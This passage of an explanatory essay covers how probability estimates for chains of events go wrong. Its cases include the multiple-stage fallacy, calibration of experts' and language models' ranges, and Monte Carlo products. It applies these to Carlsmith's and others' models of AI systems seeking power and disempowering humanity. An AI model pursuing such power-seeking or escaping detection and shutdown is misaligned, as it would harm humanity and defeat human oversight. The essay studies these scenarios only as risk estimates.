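Listing more causes has the opposite effect. In the fault-tree study, a cause seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory to explain such results, and called the splitting "unpacking". In one study, they asked Stanford undergraduates what share of American deaths had various causes. Those who judged natural causes as a whole said 58%. Others judged heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) separately, for a total of 73%. Splitting unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%. Tversky and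 Koehler argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind.

Detailed scenarios can inflate political experts' probabilities too. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts over two decades, had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts, who did better at ordinary forecasting, were especially likely to make this error. They could imagine how each scenario might come about, and judged each one more likely.

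Someone building a risk model can therefore raise or lower the total probability unintentionally. Splitting a disaster into many alternative causes tends to raise the total, while splitting one route to the disaster into many successive steps tends to lower it. Each step either happens or doesn't, so dividing the probability equally between those two outcomes gives 50%, and an assessor who stays near that figure roughly halves the product with each added step.

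### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver divided the campaign into six stages, from the summer's free-for-all through the early primaries to a possible fight at the convention. As quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver got the 2% by assuming that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which multiplies to 1.6% over all six.

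Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, used this forecast as his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them into a misleadingly small number. He thinks people do this because they underestimate how much the success of the early stages would change their view of the later ones, avoid probabilities close to 1, and forget that an outcome may be reachable without passing through every stage.

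Silver came to agree that his number was too low. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him writing in May 2016 that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Three stages at 50% each would have given him 12.5%, and nothing about Trump's prospects made six stages a better choice than three.

The case is weaker evidence against multiplying than it looks, because people remember this forecast for having failed. Trump's win favours a forecast of 12.5% over one of 1.6% by eight to one, which would be fairly persuasive if somebody had picked the forecast at random. A fair test would also include the six-stage estimates that forecasters made, or could have made, for candidates who lost.

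Silver's mistake, too, may have come more from disregarding the polls than from dividing the forecast into stages. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argued that the data had long pointed towards Trump and that Silver went beyond them. Silver admitted that he hadn't built a statistical model. He would have been just as wrong if he had ignored the polls and guessed 2% directly.

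### Judging each step as if the earlier ones had happened

The chain rule holds for any number of steps. The dispute is over whether people can supply the conditional probabilities it needs. A forecaster who estimates in August how a candidate will do in the last primaries the following June may picture him as he looks now, with all his apparent weaknesses. But those primaries matter only if the candidate has survived the earlier ones, and a candidate who has done that is probably stronger than he looked in August.

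A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. The world is either "hard", where each step has a 90% chance of happening, or "easy", where each has a 30% chance. Within each world the steps are independent. The assessor considers the two worlds equally likely.

Taken alone, each step has a probability of 60%, the average of 90% and 30%. If she multiplies these averages, she gets 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. To get the correct answer, she has to multiply the probabilities within each world first and then average the results. The probability of catastrophe is 0.9⁶, about 53.1%, in the hard world and 0.3⁶, about 0.07%, in the easy world. The average is 26.6%, nearly six times her answer.

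She was wrong to use 60% for every step, because each step that happens adds evidence that the world is hard.

| Step | Probability that the world is hard, given the earlier steps | Correct factor | Correct product so far | Product using 60% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 88% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
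| 5 | 98.8% | 89% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% | 4.7% |

Each correct factor is a weighted average of 90% and 30%, using the probabilities in the second column as weights. The factor for the third step, for example, is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. By the sixth step, the assessor should be almost certain that she is in the hard world.

Forecasters who know the rule can still get this wrong, because an imagined success is less convincing than a real one. A forecaster who watches a candidate win four stages will change his mind about the candidate, but one who merely supposes it may adjust only a little. In the example, an assessor who moves each factor only halfway from 60% to its correct value gets a total of 12%, less than half the right answer.

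She should also change her mind about whom to trust. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely usually knows of people who think it likely. If the first three steps happen, the people who expected them will have been right three times, so she should give more weight to their view of the fourth, even if she still can't see what is wrong with her own reasoning. This is hard to do in imagination, because she has to suppose that she was mistaken without knowing why.

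One remedy is to make a separate estimate for the hard and easy worlds. The assessor describes each world, judges the six factors within it and multiplies them, then averages the results across worlds. She no longer has to work out in her head what to infer from four successes. This only accounts for differences between worlds that she thought of in advance. For the rest, before judging each factor, she can at least write down the most plausible explanation of how the earlier steps happened.

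An earlier step can also make a later one less likely, so it would be a mistake to correct for this problem by raising every later factor. The trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise would be evidence that safeguards are weak, which raises his fifth factor, the chance that AI systems go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. The damage might also frighten governments into shutting the systems down, which lowers that factor. An assessor has to consider both effects and decide which is larger.

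### Steps that are almost certain

The reluctance to use high probabilities distorts the result more as the number of factors grows. Suppose the correct probability of some outcome is 90%, and a writer breaks it into 24 steps. The factors must then average about 99.6%. An assessor who gives each factor 95% because she is uncomfortable going higher will get 29%, even though each 95% might seem generous to her. A hostile writer could use this effect to make almost any outcome look improbable.

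Assessors should be willing to write 99% where the facts support it, but they can overcorrect. If the correct factors in a ten-step product are all 80% and an assessor raises them to 95% because someone warned her about the fallacy, the product goes from 11% to 60%. It is safer to merge steps that are nearly certain given the earlier ones, because then nobody has to judge whether such a step deserves 97% or 99.5%.

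Merging steps also gives a rough test of whether their number has influenced the answer. To guard against this problem, Carlsmith added an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises. One version has three: it becomes possible and affordable to build the kind of AI system he is worried about; it is much harder to build a safe one than a dangerous one that still looks attractive to deploy; and dangerous systems, once deployed, disempower humanity to a degree that amounts to an existential catastrophe. He again arrived at about 5%.

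That slightly supports his original number. It would be stronger evidence if someone else had done it, because Carlsmith already knew the product of the six premises' probabilities when he estimated probabilities for the three. A better test would randomly assign each expert to one of the two versions.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used the same three premises and gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because he had answered quickly without allowing properly for the multiple-stage fallacy. Neither 77% nor Carlsmith's 5% is a guide to the present size of the risk, but the comparison shows that multiplying didn't force Soares to a low number. Most of the gap comes from what the two men believe about AI. An assessor reluctant to give high probabilities would never write down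 95%, but a reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether Carlsmith was too timid or Soares was too sure.

A shorter list of factors is somewhat less transparent. In the three-premise version, a single number covers whether people deploy dangerous systems, whether those systems seek power and whether anyone can stop them. Two readers who disagree about that number would have to split it up again to find out why.

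Nobody seems to have measured how often people get too low a probability by multiplying a chain of factors. The examples in the debate are mostly memorable failures, and niplav's test with GPT-4, in which multiplied estimates did better than direct ones, is weak evidence against a general tendency to come out too low. Yudkowsky has described real ways to go wrong, but the evidence doesn't show that such a tendency exists.

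### Routes that skip a step

A chain of factors leaves out any route to the outcome that skips one of its steps. The less necessary the steps are, the more the product of the factors underestimates the outcome's probability.

In replying to critics, Carlsmith considered whether a catastrophe could happen without each of his premises being true. He argued that almost any catastrophe of the kind he describes would involve the last three, since they concern systems seeking power, succeeding, and leaving humanity much worse off. He also considered the first premise, that such systems are feasible, a weak requirement. That left the second and third, on strong incentives and on the difficulty of building safe systems. He thought a catastrophe could occur without these if people built systems out of mere curiosity, or accidentally deployed dangerous ones that didn't even look attractive to use.

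He doubted that such routes made up more than about half of the total risk. That limit is much looser than his own allowance of a percentage point or two, because routes making up half the total would double his product to about 10%. Soares mainly had in mind accidental deployment, along with a general category of surprises that violate one premise or another.

Listing the different routes to disaster and adding up their probabilities can lead to the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose a writer names ten routes, each with a probability of 10%, which add up to 100%. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they all depend on the same underlying condition and always occur together, it is only 10%. A reader can't tell from the list alone which case applies. Unpacking the risk into vividly described routes adds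 to the error, because each route is likely to be given too high a probability.

People often argue that something will probably go wrong because there are many ways it could, without calculating the total probability. A chain of factors at least requires its author to give a probability for every step, so readers can see which ones look too low. An informal argument from many routes should meet the same standard by giving a probability for each route and explaining how much the routes overlap.

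### Direct estimates can be too high

Carlsmith also defended chains by arguing that refusing to split a claim can hide how many separate things must be true for it to hold. Some geopolitical forecasters use short chains for this reason. A border clash can easily make people think of war, and asking whether each side would escalate at each point tends to lower the estimate.

Experiments support the worry about direct estimates. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students watch a computer draw marbles from five boxes. Each box held solid and striped marbles in proportions that the students had to learn from the draws. The students estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and of drawing a particular pair, one from each of two boxes. The draws were independent, so the correct probability for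 a pair was the product of the probabilities for its two marbles.

On average, the students' estimates were only three or four percentage points too high for single boxes, but 17 or 18 points too high for pairs. In about half the cases, a student gave a pair a higher probability than one of its parts, although a pair can't be more probable than either part. Seeing more draws made the students better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones, but it did not reduce the overestimate.

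Nilsson and colleagues think most of the students were averaging when they should have been multiplying. In their model, a person averages the probabilities of the two events, giving more weight to the less likely one. If the probabilities are 50% and 80%, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 56%, whereas multiplying gives 40%. An average can't be lower than the smaller probability, so it can't capture how quickly a conjunction becomes unlikely.

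A second experiment, with 41 students, tested whether a memory aid would help. Half could see their own estimates for the single boxes while judging the pairs. They overestimated by 8 points on average, compared with 20 points for the students who had to remember their estimates. Writing the factors down removed more than half the error, even though the students still combined them in their heads. Using a calculator would remove the rest of the error that came from combining them.

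The experiment used pairs of independent draws, so it shows that people combine probabilities badly but doesn't test how well they judge one event given another. The students also had no reason to know or care about marbles, whereas an expert may have thought about a catastrophe for years. In Wright and colleagues' study of real events, direct forecasts were no worse for compound events than for simple ones.

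A direct estimate may be too high because the assessor has averaged, and a product of factors may be too low because she hasn't updated the later factors given the earlier ones. If she gets 20% directly and 5% by multiplying, she can't conclude that one estimate is right just because the other method is biased.

She can look for the particular mistake. A chain can't be more probable than its least probable factor, so if her direct estimate for the same route is higher than one of her factors, either the estimate or the factor has to change. She can also go back to the fourth or fifth factor, imagine in detail a world where the earlier steps have happened, and see whether her number still seems right. If the direct estimate covers more routes than the chain, she should also estimate the probability of the others. Each check could move her towards either answer.

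### Turning the question round

An assessor can restate a chain of steps towards disaster as a series of safeguards that must all fail. Safety engineers picture these safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses this picture to argue that nobody should rely on a single line of defence against AI risks.

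*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, bases an estimate of AI risk on four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four failure probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier ways have failed. If each of these probabilities is 50%, the product is about 6%.

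This model uses the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's and has the same difficulty with conditioning. Suppose all four safeguards depend on how seriously governments and companies take the problem. Each safeguard fails 90% of the time if they don't take it seriously and 10% of the time if they do, and both cases are equally likely. Each safeguard still fails 50% of the time overall, but the probability that all four fail is 33%, about five times the 6% found by multiplying the four 50% figures together.

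In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the philosophers' paper, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give a higher probability of destruction than the model first suggests, because of how the layers relate to each other. He adds that any such estimate is uncertain because the range of possibilities is itself uncertain. The fault-tree experiment is a reason to take this concern seriously, since people with an incomplete list hardly noticed what was missing.

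Assessors with no reason to favour any possibility can reach different probabilities of destruction solely because they divide up the future differently. Giving each of the four safeguards a 50% chance of failing makes the probability about 6%. Treating the four survival stories and destruction as equally likely makes it 20%. Cappelen and colleagues derive their stories from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will destroy humanity if it does, and giving each premise 50% makes the probability 25%. Someone who considers only "destroyed" and "not destroyed" may say 50%. Fox and Clemen's result suggests that real experts' estimates will be drawn towards whichever figure their list of possibilities implies.

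A more radical reversal is to treat survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right. If avoiding catastrophe requires six successes and each has a probability of 50%, humanity's chance of survival is 1.6%. Catastrophe then looks almost certain, based on the same moderate numbers that made Trump's nomination look almost impossible. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classifies Soares's account of the risk as one in which any of several failures is enough, and readers who accept that account will find this setup natural. Critics can raise the multiple-stage objection against it, since the requirements for survival may be correlated and some may be unnecessary.

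Carlsmith's appendix includes versions of the argument for survival as well as for catastrophe. A good exercise for anyone making such an estimate is to write one chain that ends in the catastrophe and another that ends in its absence, then assign probabilities to the steps in each, on different days if possible. If the chains cover all the routes to each outcome, the two results should add up to 100%. Any difference from 100% is then a sign of how much the estimate depends on how the question was framed, though it doesn't show which chain is closer to the truth.

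The reversal also reveals assumptions about what counts as success. A chain of steps towards catastrophe by 2070 treats every year without a catastrophe as safe. Someone who asks how humanity could reach permanent safety will think of requirements missing from the first chain, such as keeping dangerous systems out of everyone's hands indefinitely. The two questions have different answers, so an assessor should decide which one she means before multiplying the probabilities.

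### When the order of events matters

A fixed chain of steps leaves out competing events that might happen first. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers in them, and that most analyses handle this with narrative rather than an explicit model. Experts can spend years refining the probability of each step without asking whether the steps belong in a single sequence.

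In an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a modeller who usually works in health economics tried a different structure. He started from a chain like Carlsmith's and filled it in with answers from his 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. The chain gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from AI that has escaped human control, assuming advanced AI arrives by 2070.

He then turned the chain into a race. Each step towards an AI catastrophe takes time, and meanwhile researchers might find a way to make AI reliably safe, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war might happen. Whichever of the three comes first determines the outcome. His simulation drew the dates at random from the survey answers thousands of times. He kept the probabilities of the steps fixed, so that any change would come from the new structure. The risk of an AI catastrophe fell to 6.7%.

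The spread of the survey's dates explains part of the fall. The median respondent expected a solution in 2060, a few years after the median date for a catastrophe, which was between 2054 and 2057. If only the medians are used, the solution always arrives slightly too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution before the catastrophe, so in the simulation it sometimes arrives in time. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution.

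The 6.7% is not necessarily the better number. The model treats safety as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, whereas progress may be gradual and partial. The modeller also acknowledges flaws in his survey, including ambiguous questions. Some of the probability removed from AI catastrophe moved to nuclear war and other disasters, so the total risk to humanity fell by less than the AI risk did. He says Carlsmith's simpler model is preferable for some purposes. But his result means that a reasonable change of structure would cut the original estimate by almost a third, even if a reviewer had checked every probability in the chain and found nothing to correct.

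## Putting ranges on the factors

Many assessors are reluctant to write "40%" for a factor they know little about, so they write a range, such as 20% to 60%. Readers can then see which factors the assessor is least sure of, and a computer can combine the ranges into a range for the product. How much to trust that final range depends on what the assessors meant by their ranges and whether those were wide enough.

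### What a range can mean

A range is simple to interpret for a measurable quantity, such as the hours an engineer needs to repair a pump. After many repairs, we can calculate her coverage, which is the share of her ranges that contained the actual time.

Nobody can check a range on the probability of a single event this way. Suppose the engineer puts the chance that the pump fails this year at 20% to 60%. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, points out that once we observe the outcome, the event's probability becomes one or zero, so it can never land inside her range. The range also doesn't surround a hidden "true" probability, according to Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They see no objective probability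 for an expert to estimate when an accident at a nuclear plant might start with an earthquake, a terrorist or a worker who turns the wrong dial.

Such a range may only show how much experts disagree, which is worth knowing, but experts can agree and still be wrong. Winkler and colleagues describe a European exercise in which eight teams analysed the same reactor water-supply system, and the highest estimate of its failure probability was 25 times the lowest. When all the teams used the same fault tree and data, their estimates became nearly identical, but the shared tree and data could still have been wrong.

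A range can also express how much one person expects to change her mind. Pearl, building on the statistician Bruno de Finetti, gives the example of a coin minted in a crooked gambler's basement. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. Her probability of heads is 50%, the same as for an ordinary coin, but she would change it if the gambler confessed. The range from 40% to 60% describes how far she might move. It doesn't affect a bet on a single toss, for which she should use the average, 50%. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) argues more generally that a second layer of probabilities adds nothing conceptually, because one can merge it with the first.

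This kind of range depends on what the assessor imagines learning. De Finetti warned that a clever choice of evidence could produce any range. If the assessor imagines finding out whether the catastrophe happens, her range runs from 0 to 100%. An assessor who gives 20% to 60% for one of Carlsmith's factors should therefore say what discovery would move her estimate to 20% and what would move it to 60%.

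Finally, a range may describe an unknown frequency, such as how often a type of backup generator fails to start. If people keep records of real generators, they can check the range against them. There are no such records for a large set of worlds that built powerful AI, so a frequency among those worlds is only a way of imagining the question.

A simulation program treats all these ranges alike. If some represent disagreement and others represent expected changes of mind, the range on the product has no clear meaning, so the assessor should choose one meaning for all the factors' ranges and state it.

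It also helps to ask experts about observable quantities where possible. Winkler and colleagues describe a model of fluid moving through rock that uses a single number for the spacing of fractures. Real fractures vary too much for such a number to exist, so Winkler and colleagues would ask experts about something measurable, such as the rock's permeability, and calculate the model's number from the answers. They also recommend checking that a clairvoyant could answer each question without asking for more information.

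### How often experts' ranges miss

Studies show that most experts make their ranges too narrow. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts gave ranges for 580 quantities from their own fields. Researchers could compare these ranges with the true values. A calibration test at the 5% significance level would reject about three-quarters of these experts, compared with about one in twenty if they were all well calibrated.

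Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) say in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* that many people's 90% ranges contain the true value only 40% to 60% of the time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) had found in *Calibration of Probabilities* that 20% to 50% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges, when only 2% should have.

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the models' 95% ranges contained between 9% and 44% of the true values. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found the same problem on Fermi problems. *CausalDS* (2026) tested newer models on estimating causal effects from data and found that every model performed worst on coverage, which is how often its ranges contained the true value.

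| Who gave the ranges | Stated chance | True values inside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard business students | 98% | 54% | Lichtenstein and colleagues |
| Harvard business students | 99.8% | 60% | Lichtenstein and colleagues |
| Weather forecasters, on temperature (two studies) | 75% | 73% and 79% | Lichtenstein and colleagues |
| Space-systems experts | 90% | 56% | Winkler and colleagues |
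| Atmospheric scientists | 90% | 73% | Winkler and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% | *CausalDS* |

When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested Harvard students in 1969, the percentage in the instructions hardly affected the students' ranges. A 99.8% range should miss the true value one-tenth as often as a 98% range, but the students' 99.8% ranges missed almost as often. Another group gave "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, and 47% of the true values fell outside them. Experts asked for a worst case may therefore give a number that the true value exceeds fairly often.

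People's ranges also contain the truth less often on subjects they know less about. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, people gave ranges that should have contained the truth a third of the time. The ranges did so 47% of the time for the ages of famous people, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 23% for the populations of countries. Most factors in a catastrophe estimate are less familiar than the population of a country.

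Before NUREG-1150, a large American study of reactor risk, the participating scientists and engineers practised on almanac questions and were about as overconfident as other groups. Expertise does help some people. The atmospheric scientists in the table answered questions from their own field, and three of the four who judged how material settles out of the air were well calibrated. All eleven who judged how it disperses failed the calibration test, but Winkler and colleagues warn that the test was too easy to fail because the questions were related.

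Current officials also appear overconfident when they give probabilities rather than ranges. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. The officials were answering survey questions, so they might do better with weeks to study a single problem.

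### What training and correction achieve

Training reduces overconfidence but rarely eliminates it. Alpert and Raiffa showed other groups of students how they had done on ten questions, urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and gave them ten more. Misses on their 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23% in two groups combined, and from 21% to 9% in another. In another experiment, four sessions with extensive feedback reduced misses from 39% to 12%. Clemen and Lichtendahl cite a review of five such studies in which training never eliminated overconfidence. Friedman found that even two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence in the officials' probabilities.

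The weather forecasters probably did well partly because they had practice and learned the next day whether they were right. Nobody can get that kind of feedback on a catastrophe. An assessor can practise on quantities with known answers, but we don't know how much of the improvement carries over to estimates of catastrophic risk.

The best order for the questions is less clear. Winkler and colleagues recommend asking for extreme values first, so that the expert doesn't start from a middle value and adjust too little. But in an experiment they review, participants' 98% ranges missed the true value 16% of the time when participants gave the extremes first and 8% of the time when they gave the middle value first.

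Another approach is to correct an expert's ranges afterwards. Clemen and Lichtendahl did this with an expert who had estimated how many trackable objects went into orbit in each of 26 years. The true number fell outside his 90% range in 18 of those years. They used these errors to estimate how far off his middle values were and how much too narrow each side of his ranges was. In one case, the correction left little of his original estimate. He had given a range of 572 to 865 for another year, with a middle value of 712, and the corrected range was 2 to 1,490, with a middle value of 335.

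For language models, researchers can use a simpler method called conformal prediction. They take questions with known answers, work out how much wider the model's ranges needed to be to reach the desired coverage, and widen its new ranges accordingly. This brought most of the models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* close to 95% coverage. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider without significantly improving coverage.

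All such corrections depend on new errors resembling old ones. That is a reasonable assumption for another year of space launches, but much less reasonable for a factor about AI systems that nobody has built. The statistician Leonard Savage also objected that an expert who suspects someone is adjusting her answers may start adjusting them herself in anticipation. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong reply, but believe most experts want to be well calibrated.

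The way an analyst combines several experts' ranges also matters. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and contains nothing that either expert thought likely. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and severe mistake. They would instead average the probabilities the experts give each value, which spreads the result over 0 to 11. Combinations made this way, with every expert weighted equally, did about as well on a calibration test as perfectly calibrated forecasts would. But the test sets often had only a few questions, so the test could have missed moderate errors.

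Cooke and colleagues prefer to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, and found that this produced narrower ranges with a modest loss of calibration. They also found that experts differed more than luck could explain. But Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found smaller differences between experts than between questions, so they expected test questions to help only a little in picking well-calibrated experts. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 ranges and found significant differences between experts, between questions and between studies. An expert's record is therefore useful, but it doesn't guarantee good ranges on a new question.

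### How width passes through a product

Suppose an assessor estimates three factors and is 90% confident, for each one, that her best guess is at most three times too high or too low. If each best guess is 10%, each range runs from 3.3% to 30%, and the product of the best guesses is 0.1%. Assume the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

The range for the product extends by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in either direction, as in the earlier example of an engineer with three such factors. Here it runs from 0.015% to 0.67%. The √3 appears because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and three equal, independent errors have a combined standard deviation √3 times that of one.

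Multiplying the three upper ends would give 2.7%, and multiplying the three lower ends would give 0.004%. That range is too wide for 90% confidence, because the three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Under these assumptions, it would contain the true value 99.6% of the time.

Now suppose the assessor is overconfident, and a calibrated 90% range for each factor would extend to 9 times her estimate in either direction instead of 3. Since log 9 is twice log 3, the real errors have twice the standard deviation she assumed on a log scale. A 90% range on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so her ranges extend only 0.82 of the real standard deviation and contain the true value 59% of the time.

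The product's coverage is also 59%. Both the error she assumed and the real error grow by √3, so the real error is still twice what she assumed. A simulation would reproduce her range, a factor of 6.7 either way, and would not correct her overconfidence however many draws she ran. The extra width of a recomposed range may explain the result of one of the 1993 calibration experiments, but it doesn't help her here because the product's real error grows just as fast. If the errors in the factors tend to go in the same direction, coverage falls further.

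Lichtenstein and colleagues raised this concern about the Rasmussen report, a major 1970s American study of nuclear reactor safety. The report used lognormal distributions with 5th and 95th percentiles at every level of the analysis. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that the errors would compound if experts made each distribution too narrow. In the three-factor example, coverage stays the same, but the gap between the stated and honest ranges compounds. The assessor's upper limit is 3 times too low for each factor and 6.7 times too low for the product, whose honest range is a factor of about 45 either way.

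She therefore needs to correct her ranges before she multiplies. If her past 90% ranges contained the truth half the time, and her best guesses were not biased in one direction, the same calculation implies that a range she stated as a factor of 3 should widen to a factor of about 15.

### Coverage without knowledge

An assessor who takes this advice too far can reach excellent coverage with ranges too wide to be informative. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), ranges for the gap between two groups contained the real gap in 98 of 100 test cases. But each range was about 0.94 wide, large compared with the gaps themselves, so the ranges were almost useless for judging whether a gap was close to zero.

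Good overall coverage can also hide ranges that are too wide for easy questions and too narrow for hard ones. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, describe overall coverage as a weak test for this reason. They recommend the interval score, also called the Winkler score, which takes both width and misses into account. For a range from L to U that should miss a share α of the time,

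interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × the distance from the range to the true value

The distance is zero if the range contains the true value, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 20 times the distance. If the engineer gives 10 to 30 hours for a repair and the repair takes 24 hours, her score is 20. If it takes 35 hours, her score is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. Someone who says 1 to 200 hours scores 199 in both cases.

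Because of the 20-fold penalty, experts get the best average score by reporting the range they actually believe. Widening a range by an hour at one end adds 1 to the score, but lowers it by 20 whenever the true value lies beyond the new limit. Widening therefore improves the average score as long as the chance of such a miss is more than 1 in 20. The best 90% range leaves a 5% chance that the true value falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above.

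The score works better on a logarithmic scale for quantities known only to within a multiplicative factor. The table applies this log-scale score to the earlier example, where the honest range extends a factor of 9 in either direction. It shows each range's average score divided by the honest range's average score.

| Stated range, either way | Coverage | Relative interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 59% | 1.52 |
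| Factor of 9 | 90% | 1.00 |
| Factor of 81 | 99.9% | 1.60 |

The assessor who widens her range to a factor of 81 scores slightly worse than the overconfident assessor, even though her range almost always contains the true value. Like coverage, the score only works for quantities that can be measured.

### The shape inside the range

A range gives only two points on a distribution, but a simulation requires the whole distribution. Suppose an assessor's 90% range for a factor is 2% to 38%. Each of the distributions below gives the factor a 5% chance of being under 2% and a 5% chance of being over 38%.

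| Shape | Mean |
|---|---|
| Uniform: equally likely anywhere between 0 and 40% | 20% |
| Beta: a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1 | 16% |
| Lognormal, cut off by counting any value above 1 as 1 | 13% |

The lognormal puts most of its probability near the bottom of the range, so its median is 8.7%, compared with 20% for the uniform. With three independent factors like this one, switching from lognormal to uniform distributions would make the average product almost four times as large. The assessor could make that switch without learning anything about the risk, perhaps by accepting her software's default setting.

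The lognormal suits small factors better than large ones. For a range of 10% to 90%, nearly 4% of the distribution lies above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. The tails are a problem for any distribution. Winkler and colleagues note that analysts sometimes have to extend a distribution beyond the most extreme values an expert gave, and that these invented values often matter most because they lead to the worst consequences.

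Asking for the middle value as well as the two ends rules out many shapes. If the assessor gives 9% as the middle value, the uniform distribution is wrong. For the probability of a single event, she can check the shape more directly by comparing the distribution's mean with the number she would have given without a range. The mean is the probability she should bet on, as in Pearl's coin example. If she would have said 13% and her distribution has a mean of 20%, the choice of shape has raised her estimate by about half.

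## Combining the ranges by simulation

An assessor who has given each factor a range and a shape still needs a range for the product. If every factor is lognormal, she can use a formula, as in the earlier examples. Most other shapes have no convenient formula, so she runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor and multiplies the values together, thousands of times, and she takes the range from the resulting products.

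Suppose a disaster takes three steps. The assessor thinks the first factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 60%, the second between 40% and 80%, and the third between 10% and 50%. To draw a value, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it as a percentile. If it picks 0.25 for the first factor, it takes that factor's 25th percentile, which is 30%. It draws the other two factors in the same way, multiplies the three values, records the product and starts again. Four runs might look like this:

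| Run | First factor | Second factor | Third factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 72% | 18% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 55% | 46% | 41% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 24% | 63% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 47% | 78% | 35% | 12.8% |

After 10,000 runs, the computer averages the products to get the mean, then sorts them. The middle product is the median, and removing the lowest 500 and the highest 500 leaves a 90% range. In this example, the mean is 7.2% and the standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points. Extra runs reduce only the simulation's random error, which for the mean is typically about 0.4 points after 100 runs and 0.04 points after 10,000.

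### What a simulation leaves unchanged

The assessor could have found the 7.2% without a computer by multiplying the midpoints of her three ranges (40% × 60% × 30%). When the factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, whatever shapes the distributions have.

To see why, suppose one factor, X, takes the value xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and another, Y, takes the value yⱼ with probability qⱼ. If they are independent, the pair (xᵢ, yⱼ) has probability pᵢqⱼ, so

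mean of XY = sum over all i and j of pᵢqⱼxᵢyⱼ = (sum of pᵢxᵢ) × (sum of qⱼyⱼ) = mean of X × mean of Y

The middle step holds because multiplying out the two brackets gives the terms of the double sum. For a third factor, we treat XY as a single factor and repeat the argument. Continuous distributions need integrals instead of sums, but the proof is otherwise the same.

"Independent" here means only that learning the correct value of one factor would not change the assessor's beliefs about another. The factors can still be conditional probabilities of closely connected events. If the factors tend to be high or low together, the mean of the product is higher than the product of the means.

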